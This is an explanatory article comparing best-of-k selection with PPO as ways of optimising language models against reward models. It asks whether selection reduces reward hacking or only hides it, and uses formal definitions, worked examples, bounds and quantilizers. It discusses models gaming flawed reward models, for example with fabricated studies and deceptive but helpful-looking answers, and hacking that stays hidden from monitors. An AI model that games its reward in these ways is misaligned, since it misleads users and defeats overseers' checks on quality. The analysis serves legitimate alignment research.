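# Whether best-of-k selection against a reward model reduces reward hacking or merely hides it

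## Reward models, PPO and best-of-k selection

Best-of-k selection improves a language model's answers without retraining it. The model generates k answers to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top scorer. Developers train the reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which uses the same scores to change the language model's weights, usually with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Both methods belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of techniques that turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

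PPO and best-of-k selection both raise a proxy score, the reward model's output, in the hope that the qualities developers want (correctness, usefulness, honesty) will improve with it. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises because of the reward model's errors, with no matching gain in quality and often at its expense. PPO has a reputation for reward hacking and unstable training, while selection has a reputation for avoiding both. Researchers dispute whether selection avoids reward hacking, and the answer depends on how the two methods work.

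### How a reward model gets its scores

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and a language model writes four answers. The correct explanation is that the starch in the crumb recrystallises faster at fridge temperatures. The numbers below are made up, and true quality is on the same scale as the proxy score so that the two columns can be compared.

| Answer | Proxy score | True quality |
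|---|---|---|
| A: one correct sentence about starch | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B: the same explanation, plus advice to freeze the loaf | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| C: three assured paragraphs blaming dry fridge air, with an invented study | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| D: a suggestion to buy a bread bin, with no explanation | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Nobody writes proxy scores by hand. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a model to many thousands of these choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number in place of the next word. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full. The assumption is that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, passed through the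 logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For each pair, training then minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. With the scores in the table, the predicted chance that a reader prefers B to A is σ(0.7), or about 0.67. If an annotator had compared B with C and picked B, the loss on that pair would have been about 0.97, and training would have pushed C's score down and B's up. In the example no annotator ever saw an answer like C, so nothing pushed.

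A reward model is reliable mainly on answers like the ones in its training data, because the loss constrains scores only for the kinds of answers that annotators compared. For other answers, the score is an extrapolation. A blind spot is a kind of answer that the reward model scores well above its true quality, and an exploit is a particular answer of that kind, such as C.

Reward models can miss ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on Chinese comparisons and another on 160,000 English ones, then looked at the test pairs where the models disagreed most with the annotators. In these pairs, the Chinese model gave higher scores to longer answers that made up facts. The English model gave low scores to honest admissions of missing information and high scores to deceptive answers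 that looked helpful. When one user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, an answer that wrongly called it a porridge scored higher than one that asked for more details.

A reward model's agreement with annotators on ordinary pairs also doesn't fully predict what happens once something starts optimising its score. Zheng and colleagues' reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version.

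A high score is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, sampled ten answers to each of 164 programming problems and grouped the answers by score. The scores tracked correctness more reliably at the top and bottom of the range than in the middle. These are group averages, so a few exploits among many good high-scoring answers would barely change them.

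### PPO, step by step

PPO changes the language model's weights over many rounds. Each round has four steps.

1. The current version of the model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the training code subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the base model, the version that existed before any of this training.
3. A value model, also called the critic, predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. The gap between what happened and what the value model predicted is the advantage. If the prediction for the bread question was 0.3 and the model wrote B, the advantage is roughly 0.8. For D it is −1.1.
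4. The update makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, up to a limit.

The limit in the last step gives PPO its "proximal". Write ρ for the probability of a token under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample, and A for the advantage. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

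If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage starts the round at probability 0.10, its term in the PPO objective provides no gradient to raise that probability further once it reaches 0.12. But the next round starts from the updated weights, so many small steps can still add up to a large change in the model.

The drift penalty deals with that longer journey. In place of the raw proxy score, PPO works with

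$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training and β sets the price of moving. Averaged over the model's own answers, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution over answers has moved from another. Say training has made C twenty times as likely as it was under the base model. The log ratio is then about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the effective score of C drops from 1.6 to 1.3. That is still more than B earns if B's probability has not changed, so a penalty of this size slows the drift towards C without reversing the ranking.

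Zheng and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the model from settling too early on one style of answer and to keep its outputs close to the samples the reward model was trained on. The second purpose helps guard against the reward model's blind spots, at least those far from its training data. How much the penalty helps in practice is less certain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and varied the penalty. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. The penalty acted like stopping the run early, though they warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Lambert reports that many developers who train on tasks with checkable answers now switch the penalty off.

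### What practitioners mean by instability

People criticize PPO partly because it is hard to tune. It has to coordinate four networks (the model in training, the base model, the reward model and the value model), and small changes in settings can ruin a run. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes typical problems. Batch sizes of 2,048 and 128 both made training unstable, and even with the final settings the researchers ran PPO from three random seeds and kept the best models. When a run collapsed, the value model's error rose sharply just before or at the same time.

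Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced one such collapse to two faults. They were training a model to solve competition mathematics by writing out long reasoning, and soon after training began its answers shrank and its accuracy fell. The first fault came from starting the value model as a copy of the reward model, as developers commonly do. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give low scores to unfinished ones, so the copy underestimated the early part of every answer. Early tokens therefore looked better than expected, PPO favoured them, and the answers got shorter. The second fault was that the usual method of passing the final reward back along the text shrinks it by 5% per token, so a token a hundred places from the end gets less than 1% of the signal. Correcting both faults raised the score on the American Invitational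 Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0.

Yuan and colleagues describe the reward in that experiment, a rule that checked the final answer, as "non-hackable". So PPO can collapse even without reward-model error.

Reward hacking can also occur when training is stable. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with plain PPO, the training loss converged steadily and the reward climbed, yet human and GPT-4 evaluators did not find the behaviour any better. The model had settled into patterns that earned abnormally high scores. The warning signs were longer answers, growing KL divergence and lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about its own text), and none appeared in the loss. Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse" and discuss it together with instability, but by the definitions above it is reward hacking. Stable training therefore doesn't show whether a method exploits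 the reward model, and much of the discussion of selection as the "safer" option fails to separate the two.

Instability remains a problem in reinforcement learning on language models. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) lists stalled rewards, abnormal growth in KL divergence and training that diverges among the failures, and notes that they often emerge only after long and expensive training. Some newer algorithms remove one source of instability, the value model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt instead.

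### Best-of-k selection and its uses

Selection needs almost none of this. The base model samples k answers and the procedure returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,k\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-k selection uses no value model or learning rate, and has no training run that could collapse. When k is 1, it is the same as sampling from the base model. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so stretching or shifting the reward model's scores doesn't change which one is selected. The extra computation happens at inference, where the model generates k answers to each query and only one is used.

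Researchers also value best-of-k selection as a cleaner way to compare reward models. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) used it instead of PPO, partly because PPO is unstable and partly to keep the quality of the reward model separate from the behaviour of the optimiser.

On the bread question, though, best-of-4 returns C. If the model had written only A and B, best-of-2 would have returned B. Without changing any weights, the larger sample raised the proxy score from 1.1 to 1.6 and lowered true quality from 1.2 to −0.5.

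Developers use selection in several ways, and a claim about one may not hold for the others. The simplest is to select an answer when the model responds, as in the bread example. Developers also use the winning answers as training data, fine-tuning the model to imitate them, as in RAFT (a 2023 method) and Meta's Llama 2. Papers often call this "rejection sampling", but Gao and colleagues use the same phrase for plain best-of-k.

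The remaining use of best-of-k selection is to filter the samples PPO learns from during a run. Zhang and colleagues tested several such filters on code generation, using R² (1 for a perfect linear fit) to measure how well the proxy scores of the remaining answers predicted actual correctness. With no filter, R² was 0.886. Keeping only the best-scoring answer to each prompt cut it to 0.454, while keeping the best and the worst raised it to 0.952. Some of the drop probably occurred because the best-scoring answers have a narrow range of scores, and R² tends to fall when the range narrows even if the reward model is no worse. The drop does suggest that a batch of only the best-scoring answers gives PPO a poor signal, since PPO learns from differences in score, but it doesn't show that those answers were bad.

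Best-of-k selection dates from OpenAI's early work on human feedback. Later papers usually credit Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise text in 2020. WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions by browsing the web, provided stronger evidence for the technique. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that WebGPT with best-of-64 selection outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, and that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preference. The post adds that the best-of-64 system may have won partly because it got to visit many more websites.

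It is harder to establish how best-of-k is used today. Lambert, whose book is current to November 2026, writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on each query, often use techniques related to best-of-k. Lambert describes fine-tuning on selected answers as among the "most widely used yet least documented methods" in its area, and says successful versions sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

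### The claim that selection is safer

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) present their method, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-k answers, as more stable and robust than PPO. They also say that its clear objective "helps to mitigate the problem of reward hacking by monitoring the selected samples". The protection they describe comes from a person being able to look at the selected answers before the model trains on them, not from the selection itself. A user who receives a single best-of-k answer has no such monitor.

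A stronger version, about selection itself, comes from the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. In a comment on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), the user davidad noted that human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive-looking confabulation to "I don't know". In ordinary human writing, text that looks well reasoned tends to be well reasoned, and a model that has learned to predict such writing inherits some of that correlation. Davidad argued that reinforcement learning breaks this correlation because it can strengthen whatever makes text look well reasoned without making it so. Filtering preserves the correlation because it only picks among texts the model would have written anyway. Davidad called this kind of breakage "a huge problem for RLHF that is not a problem for equally powerful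 filtering".

Sam Marks, another commenter, offered a toy model in which this happens. A language model blends three tendencies: to produce text that is true and persuasive, merely true, or merely persuasive. Raters can measure only persuasiveness. As long as the blend includes some of the true-and-persuasive tendency, selecting more persuasive samples also yields truer ones on average. Reinforcement learning, however, can change the blend. If the merely persuasive tendency adds more persuasiveness per unit of weight than the others, it ends up with all the weight, and the model loses its tendencies to produce true text. Marks did not take the example very seriously, because best-of-k selection never fails in it but sometimes fails in practice.

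Buck, who wrote the original post, doubted that the contrast holds in general. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ends at the base model's distribution, reweighted towards high-scoring answers. Buck saw no reason why that should break correlations more than best-of-k does. Which method does worse at a given score would depend on how score and true quality are jointly distributed. Erik Jenner came to accept that RLHF looked worse than filtering in this respect, but was unsure by how much. Jenner also suspected that filtering seems safe mainly because hardly anyone filters hard enough to produce answers that raters like as much as a fine-tuned model's.

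*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that when the reward model is flawed, picking the top-scoring answer can worsen reward hacking rather than reduce it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance rises and then falls as k grows.

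## What it would mean to reduce reward hacking, or to hide it

### The argument for selection, step by step

The usual case for best-of-k selection has four steps:

1. PPO's weight updates are unstable.
2. Best-of-k selection makes no weight updates.
3. So selection doesn't have that instability.
4. So selection exploits the reward model less.

The first three steps are convincing. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because reward hacking comes from a flawed objective, not from an unstable optimiser. An optimiser can work perfectly and still return a bad answer if it maximises the wrong score. On the bread question, best-of-4 correctly selected the highest-scoring answer, which was the one with the invented study.

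The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists reward hacking among the problems with the reward model and labels it "fundamental". It lists unstable reinforcement learning separately, among the problems with the trained model, and labels it "tractable". The survey notes that problems with the trained model can arise even when the reward model accurately reflects human judgement.

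In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recorded both reward hacking and a collapse of the proxy score in a single run. They trained Gemma2-9B, a Google model, with plain PPO and measured its win rate by having another language model judge its answers against those of the starting model. Reward hacking ran from about step 1,500 to step 2,500. After about step 2,600, the proxy score collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. The smaller Gemma2-2B showed reward hacking without the collapse. After about 10,000 steps, its proxy score kept climbing while its win rate slowly declined.

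Reward hacking and PPO's instability can still be linked. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards tend to become less related to quality and also make the value model's predictions harder to learn, which leads to overly aggressive updates. Both problems eased when they bounded the reward. So a defender of selection could argue that PPO's instability makes its reward hacking worse. The defender could also argue that selection can only return answers the base model already produces. Either might be true, but each is a new premise that needs its own evidence.

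### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers define reward hacking in several ways, and a method can count as reward hacking under one definition but not another. In this section, S is a method's average proxy score and Q is its average true quality.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It uses the idea of a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions or answers. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ for which

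$$S(\pi) < S(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad Q(\pi) > Q(\pi')$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the second plan does twice as much good. If the score counts the attic and bedroom, it never ranks a plan above one that does more good, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

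This definition makes no assumption about how the optimiser gets from one policy to another, so it doesn't depend on stability. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly any reward model is therefore hackable in principle. The definition is more useful with a narrower set of policies, such as best-of-k for each k up to 64. Since the average proxy score rises with k, the proxy is hackable within that set exactly when a larger k gives lower true quality than a smaller one.

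Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the optimised policy with the base policy instead. They first require the proxy score to correlate positively with true quality on the base policy's behaviour, because a score that was never any good can't stop being good. Reward hacking then means

$$Q(\pi) < Q(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

for a policy π optimised for the proxy. In their language-model experiment, with a large reward model standing in for true quality, the base model scored 16.37. Reinforcement learning without a drift penalty brought this down to 9.16, which counts as reward hacking. With a KL penalty at its best setting the result was 16.81, which doesn't.

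*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that fits selection most directly. It applies to methods with a strength setting, such as k. Reward hacking occurs when, past some threshold, true quality stays below its value at the threshold while proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish this rise and fall in true quality from three other patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

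Suppose true quality is 1.0 for the base model, 1.4 at k = 16 and 1.2 at k = 256, with the proxy score rising throughout. Best-of-256 is hacking the reward under Khalaf and colleagues' definition. It isn't under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because users still get better answers than the base model would give them. A developer needs the first definition to choose k and the second to decide whether to use selection at all.

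*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* defines reward hacking more loosely, as reaching answers with high predicted reward but without "correspondingly high" true quality. This definition covers cases that the stricter ones miss. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a prompt change that raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Nothing got worse, but it would be odd not to call the 57-point gain reward hacking.

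The loose version is hard to measure. The obvious measure is the gap S − Q, but Wahi points out that this gap changes with the score's units or starting point. Subtracting the base model's gap removes a constant offset but not a mismatch in units. Averages also hide individual failures. A fall in true quality as the proxy score rises is therefore the clearest evidence of reward hacking, but its absence doesn't show that every selected answer deserved its score.

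### Four ways to compare the methods

"Selection reduces reward hacking" also needs a comparison. Compared with the base model, selection can't reduce it at all, because the base model isn't optimising the score. Compared with PPO, there are at least four reasonable yardsticks:

- Equal KL divergence: which method has higher true quality after moving the same distance from the base model?
- Equal proxy score: which has higher true quality when the reward model rates both equally?
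- Equal compute: which does better for the same total cost of training and use?
- Best setting: which does better when k is well chosen and PPO stops at the right moment?

Researchers can compare methods at equal KL divergence from the base model even though selection changes no weights. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that selection still changes which answers come out, so its distance from the base model can be measured. But exposure to the reward model's errors depends on the direction of the move, which distance doesn't capture. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, all worthless, one of which the reward model overrates. A policy 0.280 nats from the base gives the overrated answer 15% of the time, while another only 0.013 nats away gives it 40% of the time.

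Comparing methods at equal proxy score comes closer to measuring what people usually mean by "exploits the reward model less", because it shows how much of the same apparent gain is real under each method. The comparison only works at scores both methods can reach, and best-of-k may need an impractically large k to reach a high score.

Whether best-of-k uses more compute than PPO depends on how many queries the system answers. Suppose a PPO run takes as much compute as generating 10 million answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per query, so it uses less compute than PPO up to about 670,000 queries and more after that, ignoring the compute needed for scoring.

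Judging each method at its best setting is the fairest test of what it can achieve, but it ignores how easy it is to miss that setting. Fu and colleagues' bounded reward did little to improve the win rate of PPO's best checkpoint. But at the end of one pass through the training data, the length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark was 70.8% with the bounded reward and 0.1% without it. Comparing only the best checkpoints would miss most of that difference. Finding the best setting also requires some measure of true quality, which developers lack when they rely on a reward model.

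Whether best-of-k selection or reinforcement learning comes out ahead can depend on whether they are compared at the same KL divergence or the same proxy score. Wahi built a model with five possible answers and a reward model that overrates two rare, poor ones, then compared best-of-k with a formula for ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. The formula leaves out the instability of real training. At their best settings, selection reached a true quality of 0.680 and the formula 0.666. Wahi's numbers also allow a comparison under stronger optimisation, where selection is ahead at a KL divergence of about 2.66 nats (0.406 to 0.398) but behind at a proxy score of 0.923 (0.395 to 0.398). The margins are tiny, but the order changes because ideal reinforcement learning gets the highest possible proxy score for a given KL divergence, so selection has to move further from the original model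 to match that score.

Whether best-of-k is optimal can depend on how true quality is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that well-tuned best-of-k is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, if the reward model mostly ranks pairs of the base model's answers correctly. They contrast this with a proof by Huang and colleagues that best-of-k is suboptimal for average true reward. Both results can hold, partly because they rest on different assumptions and partly because a win rate ignores the size of a loss. A method that is slightly better on 95% of prompts and far worse on the rest has a high win rate but may have a low average reward. Even in Sriraman and Block's more favourable setting, best-of-k is still open to reward hacking when k is too large.

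### Two ways to hide a flaw

"Hiding" has two meanings here, and they call for different checks.

In one form of hidden reward hacking, quality falls while the signals people watch look healthy. This can happen with PPO too, as the Gemma2-2B run shows. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found settings in which gains in proxy score were concentrated on answers that an independent check rejected, and it warns that a rising reward curve alone can mislead. The remedy is to measure quality on the kinds of answers the optimiser now favours. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* notes that over-optimisation is hard to detect during training without quality labels for such answers, although growing KL divergence or disagreement among several reward models can help.

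Instability can make a failure easier to notice. In the Gemma2-9B run, anyone watching the proxy score would have missed the thousand steps of reward hacking but seen the collapse that followed. Best-of-k selection has no training run to collapse, so it avoids the instability but also provides no such warning.

Selection hides reward hacking if the flaw stays in the reward model and the hacking reappears when conditions change. Selection at a small k may do no harm because the exploit rarely turns up among the candidates. The exploit can then appear when a developer raises k, changes the base model or trains on the selected answers. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which annotators' labels were wrong 25% of the time, about the rate of disagreement in real preference data. Performance got worse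 once k passed 16, so a developer who tested only up to 16 would not have seen the decline.

In this second sense, best-of-k can both reduce reward hacking and hide it. Best-of-16 can give users fewer exploits than PPO would, but neither method repairs the reward model, so a larger search could still exploit its blind spot. To find out which exploits remain, developers have to test at values of k well above the one they plan to use.

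### Four test cases

The table shows where the definitions agree and differ for four simple kinds of scoring error. It assumes the score is otherwise accurate, except in the third row, which uses another of Wahi's five-answer examples.

| Scoring error | True quality as k grows | Hacking, by Khalaf and colleagues? | Hacking, by Laidlaw and colleagues? | Gap between score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
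| The same constant added to every score | Rises | No | No | Present from the start, never grows |
| Independent, bell-curve noise | Rises more slowly than the score | No | No | Grows |
| An exploit that makes up half the base model's answers | Falls at once | No, because they class immediate decline separately | No, because the score was never a good proxy | Grows |
| An exploit that makes up 1 in 10,000 answers | Rises, then falls if k is large enough | Only past the threshold | Only if quality drops below the base model's | Small until k is large |

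Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect selection, which uses only the ranking of the answers. PPO is more sensitive to the scores' values. Multiplying the scores by ten changes its trade-off between reward and drift as much as cutting the drift penalty to a tenth would, and it produces the large rewards that Fu and colleagues associate with unstable value estimates. Selection has an advantage here because it ignores the scale of the scores.

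If the reward model's errors are independent of quality, the winning answer's score tends to overstate its quality, because selection favors answers with positive errors. The overstatement grows with k. If the errors follow a bell curve and vary as much as quality does, about half of each extra point of score reflects better quality. Users still get better answers, so calling this reward hacking seems too harsh, but a developer who took the score at face value would expect about twice the actual improvement. If the errors have more extreme outliers, the share of the gain that reflects quality can be smaller.

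The common exploit is the hardest case for the view that selection is safe because it stays close to the base model. In Wahi's example, half the base model's answers are worthless but receive the highest score. Best-of-2 cuts average true quality from the base model's 0.31 to 0.18, and best-of-4 cuts it to 0.05, though ordinary sampling could easily produce the same answers. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition technically excludes this case because score and quality are negatively correlated (about −0.43) on the base model's answers. The negative correlation is a reason to check a reward model on ordinary answers before optimising anything, since the check would quickly find this flaw.

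Selection looks best when the exploit is rare. A set of 16 candidates contains the exploit only 0.16% of the time. PPO samples far more answers over a training run, and each time it samples the exploit, training can make the exploit more likely. Selection at k = 16 may well produce less reward hacking than PPO, but at k = 10,000 the candidates contain the exploit 63% of the time.

Even at k = 16, selection would almost never return the exploit on any single prompt. Over a million prompts, though, the base model, sampled once per prompt, would produce it about 100 times, and best-of-16 would return it about 1,600 times if the exploit wins whenever it appears. A developer who fine-tuned on the selected answers would train the model on all 1,600.

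## How far selection can move a model's outputs

Best-of-16 can make any answer at most 16 times more likely, however bad the reward model is. PPO has no such limit, and this difference is the best argument that selection reduces reward hacking.

### The limit on any answer

Suppose the base model gives answer y with probability p. Best-of-k can return y only if at least one of the k samples is y. Each sample has a chance p of being y, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So best-of-k returns y with probability at most kp, or

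$$\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} \le k$$

The left-hand side is called the density ratio. The same reasoning works for a group of answers, such as all those that invent a study, with p as the group's total probability. This version is the useful one because any exact wording of a long answer is extremely unlikely, while the answers in a blind spot may be common when taken together.

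Best-of-k makes no answer more than k times as likely as it is under the base model. If each answer's harm is scored at zero or more, the average harm under best-of-k is therefore at most k times the base model's. For example, if the base model gives dangerous medical advice in 1 answer out of 100,000, best-of-16 gives it in at most 16 out of 100,000, even if that advice gets the reward model's highest scores. Sriraman and Block discuss earlier work in which a reward model is rated by its average squared error on the base model's answers. That average can likewise be at most k times larger on the answers best-of-k selects.

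Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probabilities. Let F be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y, counting y itself, and assume no two different answers have the same score. The winner scores no higher than y only if all k samples do, which has probability F^k. Subtracting the chance that the winner scores strictly lower gives

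$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = F^k - (F-p)^k$$

If a model gives an answer a tiny probability p, best-of-k selection returns that answer with probability of about kF^(k−1) times p, where F is the fraction of the model's samples that the reward model ranks lower. At k = 16, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and the median answer becomes about 1/2,000 as likely. Only about the top 17% of answers become more likely.

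The protection that best-of-k selection gives against exploits comes from the small number of samples. People often simplify the argument to the claim that selection can return only what the base model already produces. Taken literally, that excludes almost nothing, because, as Wahi points out, a language model normally gives some positive probability to every finite text, so nearly any exploit is already among its possible answers.

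### The distance in nats

The KL divergence between best-of-k and the base model is the average log of the density ratio over the selected answers. Write u for an answer's percentile in the base model's ranking, from 0 to 1. If every answer is individually very unlikely, the density ratio at u is ku^(k−1). The winner's percentile is the highest of k uniform random numbers, and the average log of that maximum is −1/k. Therefore

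$$\text{KL} = \log k + (k-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

The first term is the log of the limit on the density ratio. The second corrects for the winner usually being near the top of the ranking rather than exactly at it. Each doubling of k adds about 0.69 nats once k is large, so even best-of-1,000 is only 5.91 nats from the base model.

Earlier papers, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, which moves the outputs by log 2 (0.69) nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats at k = 64 and keeps growing as k increases.

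For long answers, the formula only slightly overstates the KL divergence between best-of-k selection and the base model. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the results imply that the overstatement for best-of-16 is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula was much too high for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", where a model keeps producing the same few answers. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore don't understate how far selection moves outputs from the base model, though KL divergence has other problems as a measure for comparing methods.

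Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-k beats a fresh base-model answer at most k/(k+1) of the time, as judged by the same reward model. This ceiling is 80% at k = 4, 94% at k = 16 and 98.5% at k = 64. Going from 64 to 128 samples raises it by less than one percentage point but doubles the limit on harm. By this measure, most of the gain from selection comes at small k, where the limit on harm is lowest.

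### How often selection returns an exploit

Take an exploit that outscores every other answer and has base probability p. Best-of-k returns it whenever it appears among the candidates. All k samples miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so

$$P(\text{exploit returned}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The table uses p = 1/1,000.

| k | Limit on the density ratio | KL divergence, in nats | Chance of returning the exploit |
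|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% |

Best-of-k selection can make an output at most k times as likely as it is in a single sample. An exploit with the top reward score almost reaches this limit when k is small. If it appears in a single sample with probability p, best-of-k selects it with probability close to kp. If p is 0.1%, selection is more likely than not to return the exploit once k reaches about 700.

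If an exploit scores high but not highest, best-of-k returns it more often as k grows, then less often. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers outscore it. By the exact formula, best-of-k returns it 1.4% of the time at k = 16 and 3.3% at k = 64, but only 0.003% at k = 1,000, because a sample that large almost always contains a higher-scoring answer. This decline is an improvement only if the higher-scoring answers are correct rather than worse exploits.

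PPO can in principle make the exploit the model's usual answer. With a KL penalty of size β, ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the base probability of an answer with proxy score r by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the exploit has a base probability of 1 in 1,000 and scores 2, while every other answer scores 0. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the exploit's odds by e^20, about 485 million, so the model gives almost no other answer. With β at 0.2, the exploit makes up 96% of answers. With β at 1, it makes up only 0.7%, less than under best-of-16.

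A PPO run with a strong KL penalty could return fewer exploits than selection does. A real run might also return fewer because it stops early or never samples the exploit. But the penalty protects less as the reward model's error grows, and a large enough overestimate outweighs any fixed penalty coefficient β. Selection uses only the reward model's ranking of the samples, so an exploit that wins by 2 points is returned no more often than one that wins by 0.01.

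### Quantilizers

A similar guarantee appeared in AI safety research before anyone applied best-of-k to language models in this way. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was looking for an alternative to agents that maximise a score. A maximiser told to win money on the stock market might crash the market, for example, if its score didn't account for crashes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person would be likely to take.

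Taylor proved that the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. As with best-of-k, the bound holds because selection can multiply an action's probability by at most a fixed factor, here 1/q. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on how much any action's probability can grow achieves a higher expected score.

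Best-of-k is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/k. Beirami and colleagues analyse rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until an answer reaches a set score. If that threshold admits the top fraction q of the base model's answers, rewind-and-repeat has exactly the same output distribution as a q-quantilizer. When neither method can make an answer more than 16 times as likely as under the base model, the quantilizer beats a base-model answer 96.9% of the time, as scored by the reward model, compared with at most 94.1% for best-of-16. The quantilizer also moves further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 2.77 nats against 1.84. An exploit that has the top score and a base probability of 1/1,000 makes up 1.6% of answers under either method.

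The guarantee needs assumptions, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. Carey splits true performance into the score and a hidden part that the score misses. If the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most L, and the hidden part can only make things worse, then

$$\text{expected true performance} \ge \text{expected score} - \frac{L}{q}$$

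The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be positive without limit. The base distribution might have a small average loss only because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and discard the benefits. Reward models have the same problem because they underrate some answers and overrate others. Even if their average error on the base model's answers is zero, the error after selection can be large, because selection favours overrated answers. The limit has to be calculated from the average size of the overestimates, without subtracting the underestimates.

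The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains why the assumption about the base distribution might be reasonable. A teacher may forget to include some failures in the score, but shouldn't forget mistakes they often make themselves. For best-of-k, the equivalent hope is that few of the base model's ordinary answers have flaws that the reward model misses.

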